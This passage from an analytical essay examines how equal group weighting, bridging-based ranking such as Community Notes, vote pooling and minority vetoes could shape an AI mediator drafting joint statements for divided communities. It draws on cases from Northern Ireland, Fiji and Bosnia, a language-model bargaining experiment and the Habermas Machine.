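The third was an equal-power version of instant-runoff voting. In each round, the team calculated the share of each side's voters who ranked a statement first, then averaged those shares across the sides. It removed the statement with the lowest average and moved its supporters to their next choice. Suppose all 50 Israeli Jews ranked one statement first and all 21 Palestinians ranked another first. The first statement would have 70% of first places in an ordinary count, but a third in the equal-power count. The Palestinians' statement would have the other two thirds because Palestinians made up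 two of the three sides, so the measure was affected by how the organisers drew the groups.

The joint round produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. Every statement had at least 84% agreement on each side, and nine of the ten had at least 90%. The top-ranked demand, for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, had a Dowdall score of 0.88 out of 1. No other demand scored above 0.33, although all of them had at least 90% approval, so approval rates alone would not have shown how much more the top demand mattered to participants.

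These figures are less precise than they sound. In a group of seven voters, each person accounts for 14 percentage points. If one Palestinian citizen of Israel had switched from agreeing to disagreeing with a statement, its lowest-group approval would have been at most 86%. Under this measure, the smallest group's figure can decide the result even though it is the least reliable.

The participants were also all peacebuilders who had chosen to join, so their agreement is weak evidence that the Israeli and Palestinian publics would agree. Konya and colleagues estimate that at least 70, 28, 13 and 138 people took a meaningful part in the four rounds. There was no control group, so nobody knows whether experienced human mediators would have produced similar statements with the same people. The team also withheld results for individual sides and published only selected statements, partly to prevent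 people from using the findings to cause further division.

Ranking by agreement can favour bland statements too, as the team acknowledges. People can endorse "Recognize both sides' trauma", for example, without committing to much. But participants also agreed on a substantial demand, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements. Some found the live sessions too fast for them to think properly, and one wanted participants to "see each other's faces".

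The method has since reached more people. ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* describes a dialogue and poll with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders in June 2025, and studies of representative samples of both publics. But it still presents cross-border dialogue between the publics as an aspiration. Until such a dialogue takes place, the 2024 dialogue mainly shows that equal group weight can work among people who already want an agreement.

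### How Community Notes finds agreement across a divide

The team's second test comes from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets volunteers add context to posts they consider misleading. It is the best-known example of bridging-based ranking, which favours statements approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Most of the research on it concerns ordinary political disagreement. The software works out the sides from how people vote, instead of asking them which group they belong to, as the dialogue did.

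A volunteer writes a note, and others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software then looks for numbers that come as close as possible to reproducing all the ratings. In the simplified version that Konya and colleagues describe, v(s, p) is person p's rating of note s, with 1 for helpful and −1 for unhelpful:

v(s, p) ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iₚ is how generous the person is. The last term is the match between the person's viewpoint, fₚ, and the note's slant, fₛ. It is positive if both lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. The term iₛ is the note's appeal after the software has allowed for viewpoint. A penalty discourages large values and is heavier on μ, iₚ and iₛ than on fₚ and fₛ, so the software explains as much as it can by people's viewpoints before it credits the note itself.

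Suppose there are 90 raters on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and 10 on the right, with a viewpoint of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the penalty and set μ and iₚ to zero. If everyone on the left finds a note helpful and everyone on the right finds it unhelpful, the note has 90% approval. But a slant of −1 explains every rating, so iₛ is 0, and adding another thousand raters on the left wouldn't change that. If 80% of each side finds a second note helpful, its average rating is 0.6 on both sides. Slant explains none of that average, so iₛ is 0.6.

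In this simple case, iₛ is the average of the two sides' ratings, so it is closer to the equal average than to lowest-group approval. A note that everyone on the left and 20% of people on the right find helpful scores 0.6. A note that 60% of people on each side find helpful also scores 0.6, although it has much more support on its weaker side. The Israeli-Palestinian team therefore selected answers with a high iₛ and a slant close to zero.

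The weights are also equal only if the software places the two sides equally far from the middle, which the formula doesn't guarantee. If the software put the left at −0.5 and the right at 1, the left's average rating would count twice as much as the right's. And if it uses a single line to represent viewpoints, a third community has no separate place. In the town, the software might treat C as a moderate version of A or B and miss C's objection to the detour.

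### How many notes get through

X shows a note to all its users if the note's score is high enough. The usual threshold is 0.4, according to Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*. In their data, updated to June 2026, 9.4% of notes have the status "helpful", 87.1% still need more ratings, and the rest are "not helpful". According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the system regularly recalculates scores, so a note that X has already shown can disappear as new ratings arrive.

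Some of the 87% of notes that fail may do so because they get too few ratings, not because the two sides disagree. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a similar figure, 88.5%, and suggests that some notes never receive the five ratings they need to leave their initial status, while others never attract support from a wide enough range of viewpoints. An AI mediator could partly solve the shortage of ratings by asking people for them instead of waiting for volunteers.

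It would have more difficulty with the second. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) finds that notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud easily win support from both sides, while notes about elections and Gaza get little such support because the sides disagree about what is misleading. So the method works least well on the subjects a mediator in a divided society would handle most often.

Small language communities have another disadvantage. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, finds that about 11% of notes reach "helpful" status in languages with more than 1,000 notes, compared with about 7% in languages with 100 to 999. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes. A shortage of raters is a likely cause, and a mediator might mistake that shortage for a lack of agreement.

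A few very active people can also change the results. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) find in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20% of raters provide about 80% of ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most politically polarised. When the researchers reran the software without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their "helpful" status. The simulation couldn't reproduce every detail of the live system, and the other raters might have behaved differently without those ten. Still, a town with a few hundred participants would be more exposed to this problem, so the council should limit how many ratings from one person can count.

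### Vote pooling

Horowitz proposed rewarding cross-community support long before anyone built these systems, but he applied the idea to politicians. Under vote pooling, candidates need votes from outside their own community to win, so they have a reason to moderate their positions. His preferred method is the alternative vote, in which people rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-place candidate and transfer each of that candidate's votes to the voter's next choice, repeating this until somebody does.

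Fraenkel and Grofman (2006), in *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?*, set out Horowitz's reasoning. People rarely give their first choice to another community's candidate, but they may give a second or third choice to a moderate one. Parties then have a reason to seek those lower choices and make deals with one another. Horowitz adds that constituencies must contain significant numbers of people from more than one community, and that more than one party must compete for each community's votes.

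Even then, the method can elect a hardliner. In one of Fraenkel and Grofman's examples, communities X and Y each have a moderate party and a hardline party. X's hardliner has 30% of first choices and its moderate has 21%, while Y's moderate has 34% and its hardliner has 15%. Y's hardliner is eliminated first, and its votes bring Y's moderate to 49%. X's moderate is eliminated next, and its voters prefer X's hardliner to anyone from Y. X's hardliner wins with 51%, although 55% of voters gave a moderate their first choice.

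Fiji was the first country to adopt the alternative vote for national parliamentary elections in order to reduce ethnic conflict. Its population was about 52% indigenous Fijian and 44% Indian, and a coup in 1987 had brought an indigenous Fijian government to power. The 1997 constitution introduced the system, which let voters tick one party and leave the remaining rankings to its officials if they wished.

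In the constituency of Nadroga in 1999, the indigenous Fijian governing party led the mainly Indian Labour Party by 6,377 votes to 6,239. A smaller indigenous Fijian party, allied with Labour, had 1,667. After it was eliminated, nearly all of its votes went to Labour, which won by 7,906 to 6,411. Votes had crossed the ethnic divide, as Horowitz hoped, but 92% of voters nationwide had let party officials rank the candidates for them. Those officials mostly wanted to defeat the government, and their deals didn't include compromises on the main ethnic disputes.

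Labour won a majority in parliament although only 1.9% of indigenous Fijians made it their first choice, and Fiji had its first Indian prime minister. The moderate alliance that had negotiated the constitution lost badly. A year later, indigenous Fijian extremists overthrew the government. In the 2001 election, the moderates lost again and a hardline indigenous Fijian government took office. Horowitz accepts that the system did not achieve its aims in that election, according to Fraenkel and Grofman's reply to him, *The failure of the alternative vote as a tool for ethnic moderation* (2006).

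In his defence, Fiji only partly followed his advice. It filled 46 of the 71 seats through separate communal elections, so candidates had an incentive to seek votes from the other community in only 25. Fiji also had a long history of ethnic tension, and even Arms (2006), who argues that the alternative vote divided the country, thinks it would be naive to blame the voting system for everything. But Fraenkel and Grofman calculate that moderate parties would have done better in both elections under proportional representation, which is harder for a supporter of vote pooling to explain.

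The record elsewhere is not much more encouraging. According to Fraenkel and Grofman, Horowitz believes that mixed constituencies helped produce a coalition of Malay and Chinese parties in Malaysia, but that the parties lacked incentives to keep compromising. In Northern Ireland, people rank candidates for several seats in each district. Horowitz thinks this encouraged some vote pooling in the early 1970s but gave parties too little incentive to form coalitions across the divide. With several seats available, a candidate needs a smaller share of the vote to win and can more easily rely on one community.

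A theory is hard to test when almost every failure can be blamed on incomplete adoption. But vote pooling differs from lowest-group approval in how much support it requires from each community. A candidate under the alternative vote needs a majority of the remaining votes in a constituency and can get it with very little support from one community, whereas a statement with high lowest-group approval must have real support in all of them. Fiji's experience also gives an AI mediator a reason to ask people directly whether they approve of the final text, because approval that leaders arrange on their behalf may not last.

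### When one person counts for more

The main objection to equal group weight is also the argument for population weighting, that a resident of C would count for six times as much as a resident of A. This is a strong objection to choosing by the equal average, because Q wins that way even though most of the town doesn't approve of it. In a town of 10,000, the council would have to tell 5,150 people that their numbers didn't matter. The council can protect a minority from permanent defeat without letting minorities choose the outcome.

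The objection has less force against a 50% minimum in every community, since any draft that passes also has the support of at least half the town, so no majority has to accept something it opposes. But the rule still gives residents of smaller communities more power to block a draft. If 501 of C's 1,000 residents reject it, the draft fails even if the other 9,499 people in town approve, which gives about 5% of the population an informal veto.

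Whether one community should be able to block a draft depends on what happens if it does. Suppose the council wants a joint statement in the name of all three communities. A draft that most of C rejects would misrepresent C. If C blocks it, A and B can still publish their own statement, and nobody loses a right. In this case the council should require majority approval in each community and accept that there may be no joint statement.

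A decision about the procession is different because something happens even if every draft is rejected. If the old route continues by default, A can get what it wants by rejecting Q and R. If the procession can't take place without an agreement, B or C can stop it by rejecting every draft. Equal group weight then favours whichever community prefers the default, so before anybody votes, the council should decide what will happen if no draft passes.

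## Minority vetoes

Requiring 50% approval in every community already gives C something like a minority veto over any draft, for any reason. Power-sharing states usually set out their vetoes in law and intend them for vital interests, meaning matters that a community regards as basic to its identity or its members' life chances. In the town, B could fairly say that a procession past its place of worship affects its vital interests, but it would have more trouble saying this about the colour of the stewards' jackets, unless the council had picked the colour of A's flag.

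### How often groups would use a veto

Lijphart gave three reasons why groups should rarely use their vetoes, which McCulloch (2017) quotes in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*. If a group vetoes too often, others may veto what it wants. Having a veto also makes a group feel secure, so it seldom needs to use it. And every group can see that government would be deadlocked if they all used their vetoes freely.

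*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* takes up Horowitz's reply that a veto rewards parties for calling more and more things vital. If B's leaders can stop a new car park by calling it a threat to their community, they have a reason to call it one. A rival party in B can then accuse them of weakness whenever they let something pass.

Lijphart's reasons assume that each group wants the shared government to get things done. Retaliation is a weak threat against a group that likes things as they are, because such a group has few proposals for others to veto. Deadlock may suit a party that wants a weaker central government. So a veto that is harmless in one country could paralyse the government in another.

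### Who can block what

Designers of a veto have to decide who holds it. Corporate rules name the groups in advance, as Bosnia's constitution does with Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Naming them can persuade a nervous group to sign a peace agreement, but it leaves people outside the named groups without protection. Liberal rules give the veto to any group that can gather enough votes. They adjust as the population changes, although a high threshold can shut out small groups.

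A restrictive minority veto applies only to listed subjects, such as language or education, while a permissive one applies to anything. Limiting the veto to a list prevents groups from using it to obstruct ordinary business, but McCulloch warns that the strongest party at the negotiations may keep other groups' concerns off the list.

Finally, Haymond distinguishes vetoes by their effect. Delaying vetoes suspend a bill while the groups negotiate, direct vetoes defeat it, and indirect vetoes raise the number of votes it needs. If a bill needs a majority in group B and B votes as a bloc, an indirect veto has the same effect as a direct one, since B can defeat the bill.

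| Veto | Who can use it | Subjects | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's petition of concern | 30 assembly members, now from at least two parties | Almost anything | The bill needs support from both unionists and nationalists |
| Belgium's alarm bell | Three quarters of a language group's members in either house | Bills that could gravely damage relations between communities | Suspension for 30 days while the cabinet looks for a solution |
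| Bosnia's vital-interest clause | A majority of Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in the upper house | Whatever they declare destructive of a vital interest | If another group objects, a commission and then the Constitutional Court |
| Bosnia's entity voting | Two thirds of the members from either of the country's two regions | Anything | The bill fails |
| North Macedonia's double majority | A majority of the members from minority communities | Listed subjects | The bill fails |
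| Cyprus's separate majorities (1960) | A majority of Greek or of Turkish Cypriot representatives | Taxes, electoral laws and municipalities | The bill fails |

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. Unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom and nationalists want a united Ireland. Under the 1998 peace agreement, any 30 of the 108 members could sign a petition of concern against any decision. The decision then needed the support of either a majority of the assembly, including majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% of the assembly, including at least 40% of each side.

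Members tabled seven petitions between the 1998 agreement and the assembly's suspension in 2002, then 33 from 2007 to 2011 and 118 from 2011 to 2016. This looks more like the runaway growth that Horowitz predicted than it should, because members could table separate petitions against parts of the same bill. McCulloch reports that the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) tabled 46 against amendments to a single welfare bill. Between the last two periods, the number of topics members petitioned on rose from 21 to 33, or from about five to seven a year, while the number of petitions nearly tripled, from about eight to 24 a year. These figures are uncertain, since *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* counts only 19 petitions on welfare reform out of a total of 159.

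The DUP's size explains much of the rise in petitions. Until 2002 no party had 30 seats, so every petition needed signatures from at least two parties. From 2007 the DUP could act alone, and it signed more than 70 petitions between 2011 and 2016, mostly without other parties' support. Its rivals had to cooperate with each other to retaliate, which weakened the first of Lijphart's safeguards.

McCulloch also sorted the petitions from 2011 to 2016 by topic. About 70% would have qualified under a fairly broad list of vital interests, such as whether driving licences should carry the Union flag. Another 12% concerned equality but had no particular communal aspect, including those on welfare reform and same-sex marriage. The remaining 18% were doubtful. For example, the DUP and Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, had each used petitions to stop investigations of their own members. McCulloch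 had to make these judgments because the parties seldom said which vital interest was at stake. Horowitz expected parties to exaggerate their communal interests, but parties in Northern Ireland could often use a petition without mentioning any.

The DUP blocked all five motions for same-sex marriage in those years. One of its members told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest for most people "in both communities". If that were true, neither community would need a veto to protect traditional marriage from the other. Other parties misused petitions too. *Petitions of Concern* (Schwartz, 2014) criticises Sinn Féin, the Greens and the Alliance Party, whose members register as "other", for using one against a stricter abortion law, though Schwartz approves of the result.

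Petitions did not stop the assembly from legislating. Schwartz counts 86 laws from 2007 to early 2014, only 15 fewer than in Scotland, where the parliament had wider powers and no such veto. But nobody knows how many bills parties never introduced because they expected a petition. Northern Ireland also has a far more powerful veto, because the largest unionist or nationalist party can bring down the government by leaving it. The government stopped functioning from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to early 2024, and a count of petitions leaves out those years.

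### The reform and the Irish-language schools bill

In 2020, the parties agreed to use petitions "only in the most exceptional circumstances and as a last resort", and that signatories must state their reasons. A 2022 law requires the 30 signatures to come from more than one party and at least 30 members to confirm the petition after 14 days. Members can no longer use petitions to block disciplinary motions against one another or motions with no legal or procedural effect. The assembly has also shrunk to 90 members, so 30 signatures are now a third of its members, up from 28%. According to Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (2026), plans for a committee to check petitions on equality grounds have still not been carried out.

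A petition in November 2026 tested these rules. The DUP tabled it against a bill from Sinn Féin's Pat Sheehan that would make the education department plan the workforce for Irish-medium schools, and the smaller Ulster Unionist Party signed. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that the DUP's leader linked the petition to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" over Drumcree, a long-running dispute about a parade. The DUP had already threatened in late October to block Sinn Féin's business because of that dispute, according to Love Ballymena's *DUP threatens to block Sinn Féin business at Stormont* (2026). The Ulster Unionist leader objected instead that the bill cost too much and duplicated existing work.

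Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that 43 of the 73 members present voted for the bill on 24 November, but it fell because it lacked cross-community support. Sheehan called the petition a disgraceful abuse of a protection for minorities. The DUP's David Brooks replied that his party had used a lawful mechanism.

Both men have a point. The petition followed the rules, but neither the parade nor the cost of the bill is a reason to think more teachers for Irish-medium schools would harm unionists. Requiring two parties to sign was little help when both came from the same side. This is only one petition, and members tabled none between January 2020 and January 2022, so the reform may still have discouraged others. But it didn't stop the DUP from using a veto on one matter to pressure Sinn Féin over another.

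The rules also affect how much power each party has. Alex Schwartz of the University of Glasgow measures this with an index that counts how often a party's vote would change the result if every combination of the other votes were equally likely. If all three communities in the town have a veto, each one's vote matters only when the other two both vote yes, which happens in one combination in four. A's power falls from 100% to 25%, and B's and C's rise from zero to 25%. At a seminar in December 2026, Schwartz estimated that the cross-community rules reduce Alliance's power by about 41 percentage points on this kind of measure, and that only the DUP gains. His calculation assumes that the DUP and Sinn Féin are as likely to vote together as any other parties, so it describes the rules better than it describes everyday politics.

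### Belgium, Bosnia, North Macedonia and Cyprus

Across countries, veto rules go together with broader inclusion in government, but individual cases show more about how groups use them. Belgium's alarm bell is the mildest veto in the table, and groups have used it only twice. To trigger it, three quarters of the Dutch-speaking or French-speaking members of a house must sign a motion with reasons, which they can do only once per bill. The bill then goes to a cabinet with equal numbers from both language groups, which must agree unanimously on a solution before parliament votes again. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* notes that the government would almost certainly have to resign if the cabinet failed to agree.

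Belgium has moved many sensitive subjects to its regions and language communities, and Haymond argues that this leaves the federal parliament with fewer decisions worth vetoing. Restraint in using Belgium's delaying veto may therefore not be due to the delay alone. An AI mediator with a 30-day delay might face many more vetoes if it handled every dispute in a town.

Bosnia offers a more direct comparison because its parliament has two vetoes. A group that uses the vital-interest clause may have to defend its claim before the Constitutional Court, which ruled on nine such cases between 1996 and 2013 and found a threat to a vital interest in four. The other veto, entity voting, requires no reasons. If a bill lacks the support of a third of the members from each region, a commission has three days to find a compromise, and after that two thirds of either region's members can defeat the bill.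 Bosnian Serb parties have used this veto many times to keep the central state weak, so the deadlock Lijphart warned about gives them little reason to hold back.

McCulloch suggests that groups use the vital-interest clause less, and that part of the reason is that they have to justify using it. Haymond offers another explanation, that a group with access to the easier veto has little reason to use the harder one. Both could be right, and we can't separate the two explanations using the Bosnian record. Anyone who adds a demanding veto to an AI system should therefore check whether the system also offers an easier way to block things.

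North Macedonia limits its minority veto to listed subjects, including language, education, symbols and municipal boundaries. A bill on any of these subjects needs both a majority of the whole parliament and a majority of the members who say they belong to minority communities. Grouping all the minorities together favours the largest one, the ethnic Albanians, because smaller minorities can't block anything without them. In the town, B would make up three quarters of the combined population of B and C, so a joint veto would leave C with no veto of its own. Haymond found little information about how the Macedonian veto works in practice, so it is unclear whether the list has prevented abuse.

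Cyprus also listed the subjects open to veto, but this didn't prevent a crisis. The 1960 constitution required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives for laws on taxes, elections and municipalities. In 1961, Turkish Cypriots believed the government was taking too long to fill their quota of public jobs. Schwartz describes how their representatives blocked new tax laws to gain leverage as the old ones were about to expire. President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, applied the old laws anyway. The dispute escalated, and power-sharing collapsed amid renewed violence.

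Schwartz reads the Cyprus case as showing that groups can misuse a veto even when it covers only listed subjects, while McCulloch thinks the list was too narrow. These readings are compatible, since the Turkish Cypriots had no veto that would get the jobs filled and used the one they had. In both Cyprus and Northern Ireland, a party blocked one thing because it was angry about another, although Cyprus's veto was restrictive and Northern Ireland's was permissive.

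### The case for letting groups say what is vital

McCulloch argues that a permissive veto can encourage moderation, mainly because nobody can predict which subjects will become vital. A road scheme would not normally appear on a list of communal interests, but the planned A5 dual carriageway in Northern Ireland would improve the link between Derry and Dublin, so it matters to nationalists and unionists for reasons beyond transport. If a group can't protect itself within the system on a subject like this, it has less reason to support the system.

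She also thinks the petition's liberal element, which let any 30 members sign whatever their community, encourages cooperation. Unionist and nationalist parties signed at least four petitions together. To reduce misuse, she recommends a high threshold that forces parties to work together and a duty to explain what harm the decision would cause.

The 2020 and 2022 reforms adopted much of this advice, so the schools bill also tests McCulloch's argument, and the result is not encouraging. Parties from one side could still meet the threshold by themselves. She had warned that a duty to give reasons left unclear who would assess them, and this is still unresolved. Without an assessor, a party can meet the requirement by writing down almost anything. Her point about unpredictable subjects still holds, though, and is a good reason to examine each veto instead of relying on a fixed list.

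### Vetoes that need a reason others could accept

*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* proposes that an independent body examine the reasons for a veto. A community would still decide for itself what is vital to it. But because a veto stops a decision for everybody, the community would also have to defend the veto with reasons that others could accept as free and equal citizens, such as equality, safety or freedom of religion. If the body judged the reasons inadequate, the majority could go ahead. This standard comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who called reasons of this kind public reason.

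Suppose B vetoes the old route because the music drowns out B's services. Everyone can see the value of worshipping undisturbed, so this reason can support a veto. If B says instead that the procession offends its god, the veto fails, even though many of B's members may care more about the offence than about the noise.

The proposal uses human rights law to make the test more definite, but its own example shows how this could disadvantage a minority. A bill would transfer the allocation of public housing from parliament to local councils, and a community objects because councils have discriminated against it. International law protects the right to adequate housing but doesn't specify which level of government should allocate it, so the veto fails. If the councils discriminate again, the community can complain then. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* accepts this result because nobody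 could be sure in advance that a violation would occur. But a minority with that history wants a veto because it doesn't trust remedies that come after the harm.

Schwartz anticipated this difficulty in 2014. He argued that if a reviewer applied human rights standards strictly, virtually none of the petitions up to then would have succeeded, and that if the reviewer applied equality duties broadly, almost any decision could face a veto. Under his more recent proposal, a reviewer would presume that subjects such as flags, language and national identity are legitimate grounds for a veto, and the other side could rebut this by showing that the decision would do no appreciable harm. He thinks the petition against the schools bill might fail that test because the claimed harm to unionists looks "strained". This version seems better suited to minorities, since they don't have to prove in advance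 that a majority will mistreat them.

Whichever standard applies, somebody has to deal with cases where both sides have good reasons. A can also appeal to freedom of religion, because the procession is part of its worship. One option is a permanent umpire that uses the proportionality test familiar from constitutional courts. The umpire would ask four questions about both the proposal and the veto:

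- Does it have a legitimate aim? B wants quiet during services, and A wants to hold its procession.
- Does it serve that aim? A veto on the old route does nothing for B's services if the procession takes place when there aren't any.
- Would something less drastic work? If A stopped the music near the building, B might not need to block the whole route.
- Are the costs in proportion? Losing a traditional route could be too high a price for ten minutes of quiet, or it could be reasonable if the procession lasts all day.

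An umpire that questioned only the veto would give an advantage to whoever made the first proposal. Examining both the veto and the proposal can also produce a compromise that neither side had offered. The communities would learn from the rulings which vetoes are likely to succeed, and might drop weak ones before raising them.

### When a community rejects the umpire

All of this depends on the communities accepting the umpire's authority. Bosnia's Constitutional Court has two Bosniak, two Croat and two Serb judges, and three international ones. Bosnian Serb parties have nevertheless disputed its legitimacy and suspended its rulings in their region. They have also made the removal of the international judges a condition for appointing new Serb ones. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* suggests that equality and human rights commissions might do better than courts, partly because their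 opinions are usually only advisory. The paper also acknowledges that a community can ignore such opinions.

Suppose C objects to the detour because its religion forbids another faith's images in its streets. C tells the council that no outsider may judge its objection and that it doesn't recognise human rights law as a standard for sacred matters. The umpire hears the case anyway and rejects the veto.

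The umpire may be right by the standard of public reason, which depends on what C ought to accept if it wants to treat others fairly, not on what it will accept. But Lijphart wanted vetoes so that minorities would keep cooperating. If C leaves the council or blocks the street, a well-justified decision will still have led to the conflict that a veto should prevent. If the umpire backs down, every community learns that rejecting the umpire is the easiest way to win.

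No wording of the test can rule this out, but the council can make it less likely. The communities could choose the umpire and its standards together, before they know which disputes will come up. A failed veto could still delay the decision by 30 days, giving the community some time to negotiate. The umpire should never be able to make a community endorse a joint statement, so nobody needs to rule on C's reasons for refusing to sign one.

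An AI system that drafts the town's proposals shouldn't also be the umpire, because it would be judging objections to its own work. C might also reasonably suspect that developers had trained it mostly on the preferences of people more like A. The system could still help by explaining each side's reasons in terms the other side might recognise, provided that each community can correct the account of its own reasons.

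### What a community could block in an AI system

A veto over a draft is the simplest kind to give a community, since A and B can still publish their own statement if C blocks a joint one. The system can add C's objection to that statement, in words C has approved. A delay makes sense because a model can write a new version in seconds, but people may need a couple of weeks to discuss it. The council should copy Belgium's limit of one veto per text. Otherwise, a community could object separately to every sentence, as the DUP did with the amendments to the welfare bill.

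Vetoes over topics are more dangerous. Suppose B asks the system not to discuss who owned the land under its place of worship a century ago. If the system complies, it withholds information from A and from members of B who want to know. No community should be able to veto a well-established fact. It would be better to leave the topic out of joint sessions for a while but still answer residents who ask about it, saying who makes each disputed claim. Facilitators in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue similarly narrowed a red line so that participants could still discuss the causes of the October 7th attack.

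Objections to terms are easier to accommodate. Nationalists usually call Northern Ireland's second city Derry, and unionists usually call it Londonderry. A system can use both names with little harm to anyone, so communities could have a broad right to object to labels. If A and B each reject the other's name for the procession, the system can describe the event without using either. But the system should refuse a community's request for a term that settles the argument in its favour, such as "illegal march" for an event that no court has banned.

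The default matters as much with a veto as it does with the 50% rule. If the old route continues after a block, B's veto over new proposals doesn't help B on the matter it cares about most. The council could have the default expire, for example by allowing the old route this summer but not next summer unless all three communities renew it. That would put pressure on A instead. A temporary compromise, such as the old route without music, would spread the pressure more evenly.

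The council also needs a rule about who can invoke a veto. If any user could block a draft by claiming to speak for C, a resident of A could pretend to be from C and block one. If only C's leaders could invoke the veto, they might use it for their own purposes, as parties in Northern Ireland did to stop investigations of their members. If C has 1,000 residents, a petition from 100 of them could suspend a draft, and a secret ballot of C's residents could then decide whether the veto stands. The power of a veto could also depend on the size of the group that holds it.

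### Language models bargaining under unanimity

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment on how language models behave when everyone has a veto. One model played all three representatives, each instructed to get the best result for its own group. One representative publicly asked for a plan, another chose a single plan to put to a vote, and all three voted on it. If anyone voted no, each group got a fallback payoff.

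The main experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, in 60 games. Each game had four plans, including the fallback. Two plans made every group better off than under the fallback. The plan that gave the proposer the highest payoff also helped the third group, but it left the group that had made the request worse off than under the fallback. The table shows the payoffs from one game.

| Plan | Proposer | Group that made the request | Third group |
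|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer could have earned 51 or 57 points with a plan that benefited everyone. Instead, it proposed a plan that would have earned it 77, and it got 41 because the group that would have lost nine points voted no.

The proposer was told that it needed three yes votes, but it offered a plan that helped every group in only 6 of the 60 games. Ali then gave a second copy of the proposer the same information, plus a count of how many groups would gain from each plan. With the counts, 31 games ended in an agreement that helped every group, an increase of about 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59). The voters never saw the counts. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped every group, and the group at risk vetoed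 all 83 offers that would have harmed it.

The improvement is large, but the starting point was very low. If one of the four plans were chosen at random, half the time it would be a plan that helps everyone, so the proposer with the counts did only about as well as chance. In all 60 games, the group that stood to lose asked for a plan that helped everyone. If the proposer had always put that group's request to a vote, every game would have included a vote on such a plan, though Ali didn't test this as a voting rule.

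An earlier part of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare unanimity with majority rule. The groups' interests conflicted in 12 games, each played with and without messages between the representatives. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers in these games passed, all at one group's expense, while under unanimity only two passed, both of which helped everyone. When Ali included six more games in which all the groups wanted the same plan, the worst-off group did about five points better on a 100-point scale under unanimity. Vetoes therefore protected the minority group, but usually by preventing any agreement.

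These games are much simpler than a dispute between communities. The representatives knew exactly what each plan was worth, had a short list of options and got only one final offer. The same model played every role in each game, and the games left out concerns about dignity and the next election. Neither model is among the strongest now available, so newer ones may make better offers.

The finding about who writes the proposal is useful to the town because an AI mediator is usually the proposer, choosing which draft people vote on. It has no group of its own to benefit, but it could still keep presenting drafts that please A and another community while C loses. Before each vote, it should check how each community would fare under every draft compared with the default, and include any compromise that a likely objector has asked for. The council should publish those requests alongside the votes.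 In Ali's example, anyone who saw only the votes would blame the group that said no, although that group had asked for a plan that would have left all three better off.

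## Vetoes in proportion to group size

The vetoes in Ali's bargaining games usually prevented any agreement. A milder veto would let each group reject a limited number of drafts, in proportion to its size. Recent interest in this idea comes partly from criticism of the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for drafting group statements.

### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The system acts like a mediator who meets each person privately and then suggests a text. Groups usually have five members, and a round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

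1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 drafts of a group statement. The team had trained this model on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule, and keeps the winner. The system repeats this process to produce several finalists.
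5. The participants rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner again.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the participants rank those too, and they finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares drafts two at a time. If one draft beats every other draft by a majority, it wins. Sometimes the majorities run in a circle: draft 1 beats draft 2, draft 2 beats draft 3, and draft 3 beats draft 1. The method then compares chains of victories, with the strength of each chain measured by its narrowest win. Tessler and colleagues chose the method because similar drafts don't split the vote under it.

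### Results for majorities and minorities

The study involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants still preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. But the mediators weren't professionals, and the experiment left out the critique round, so it doesn't show how the system compares with an experienced peace mediator. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view.

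In the main experiments, participants preferred the statement revised after the critiques to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. In a separate experiment where people only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, agreement did not change.

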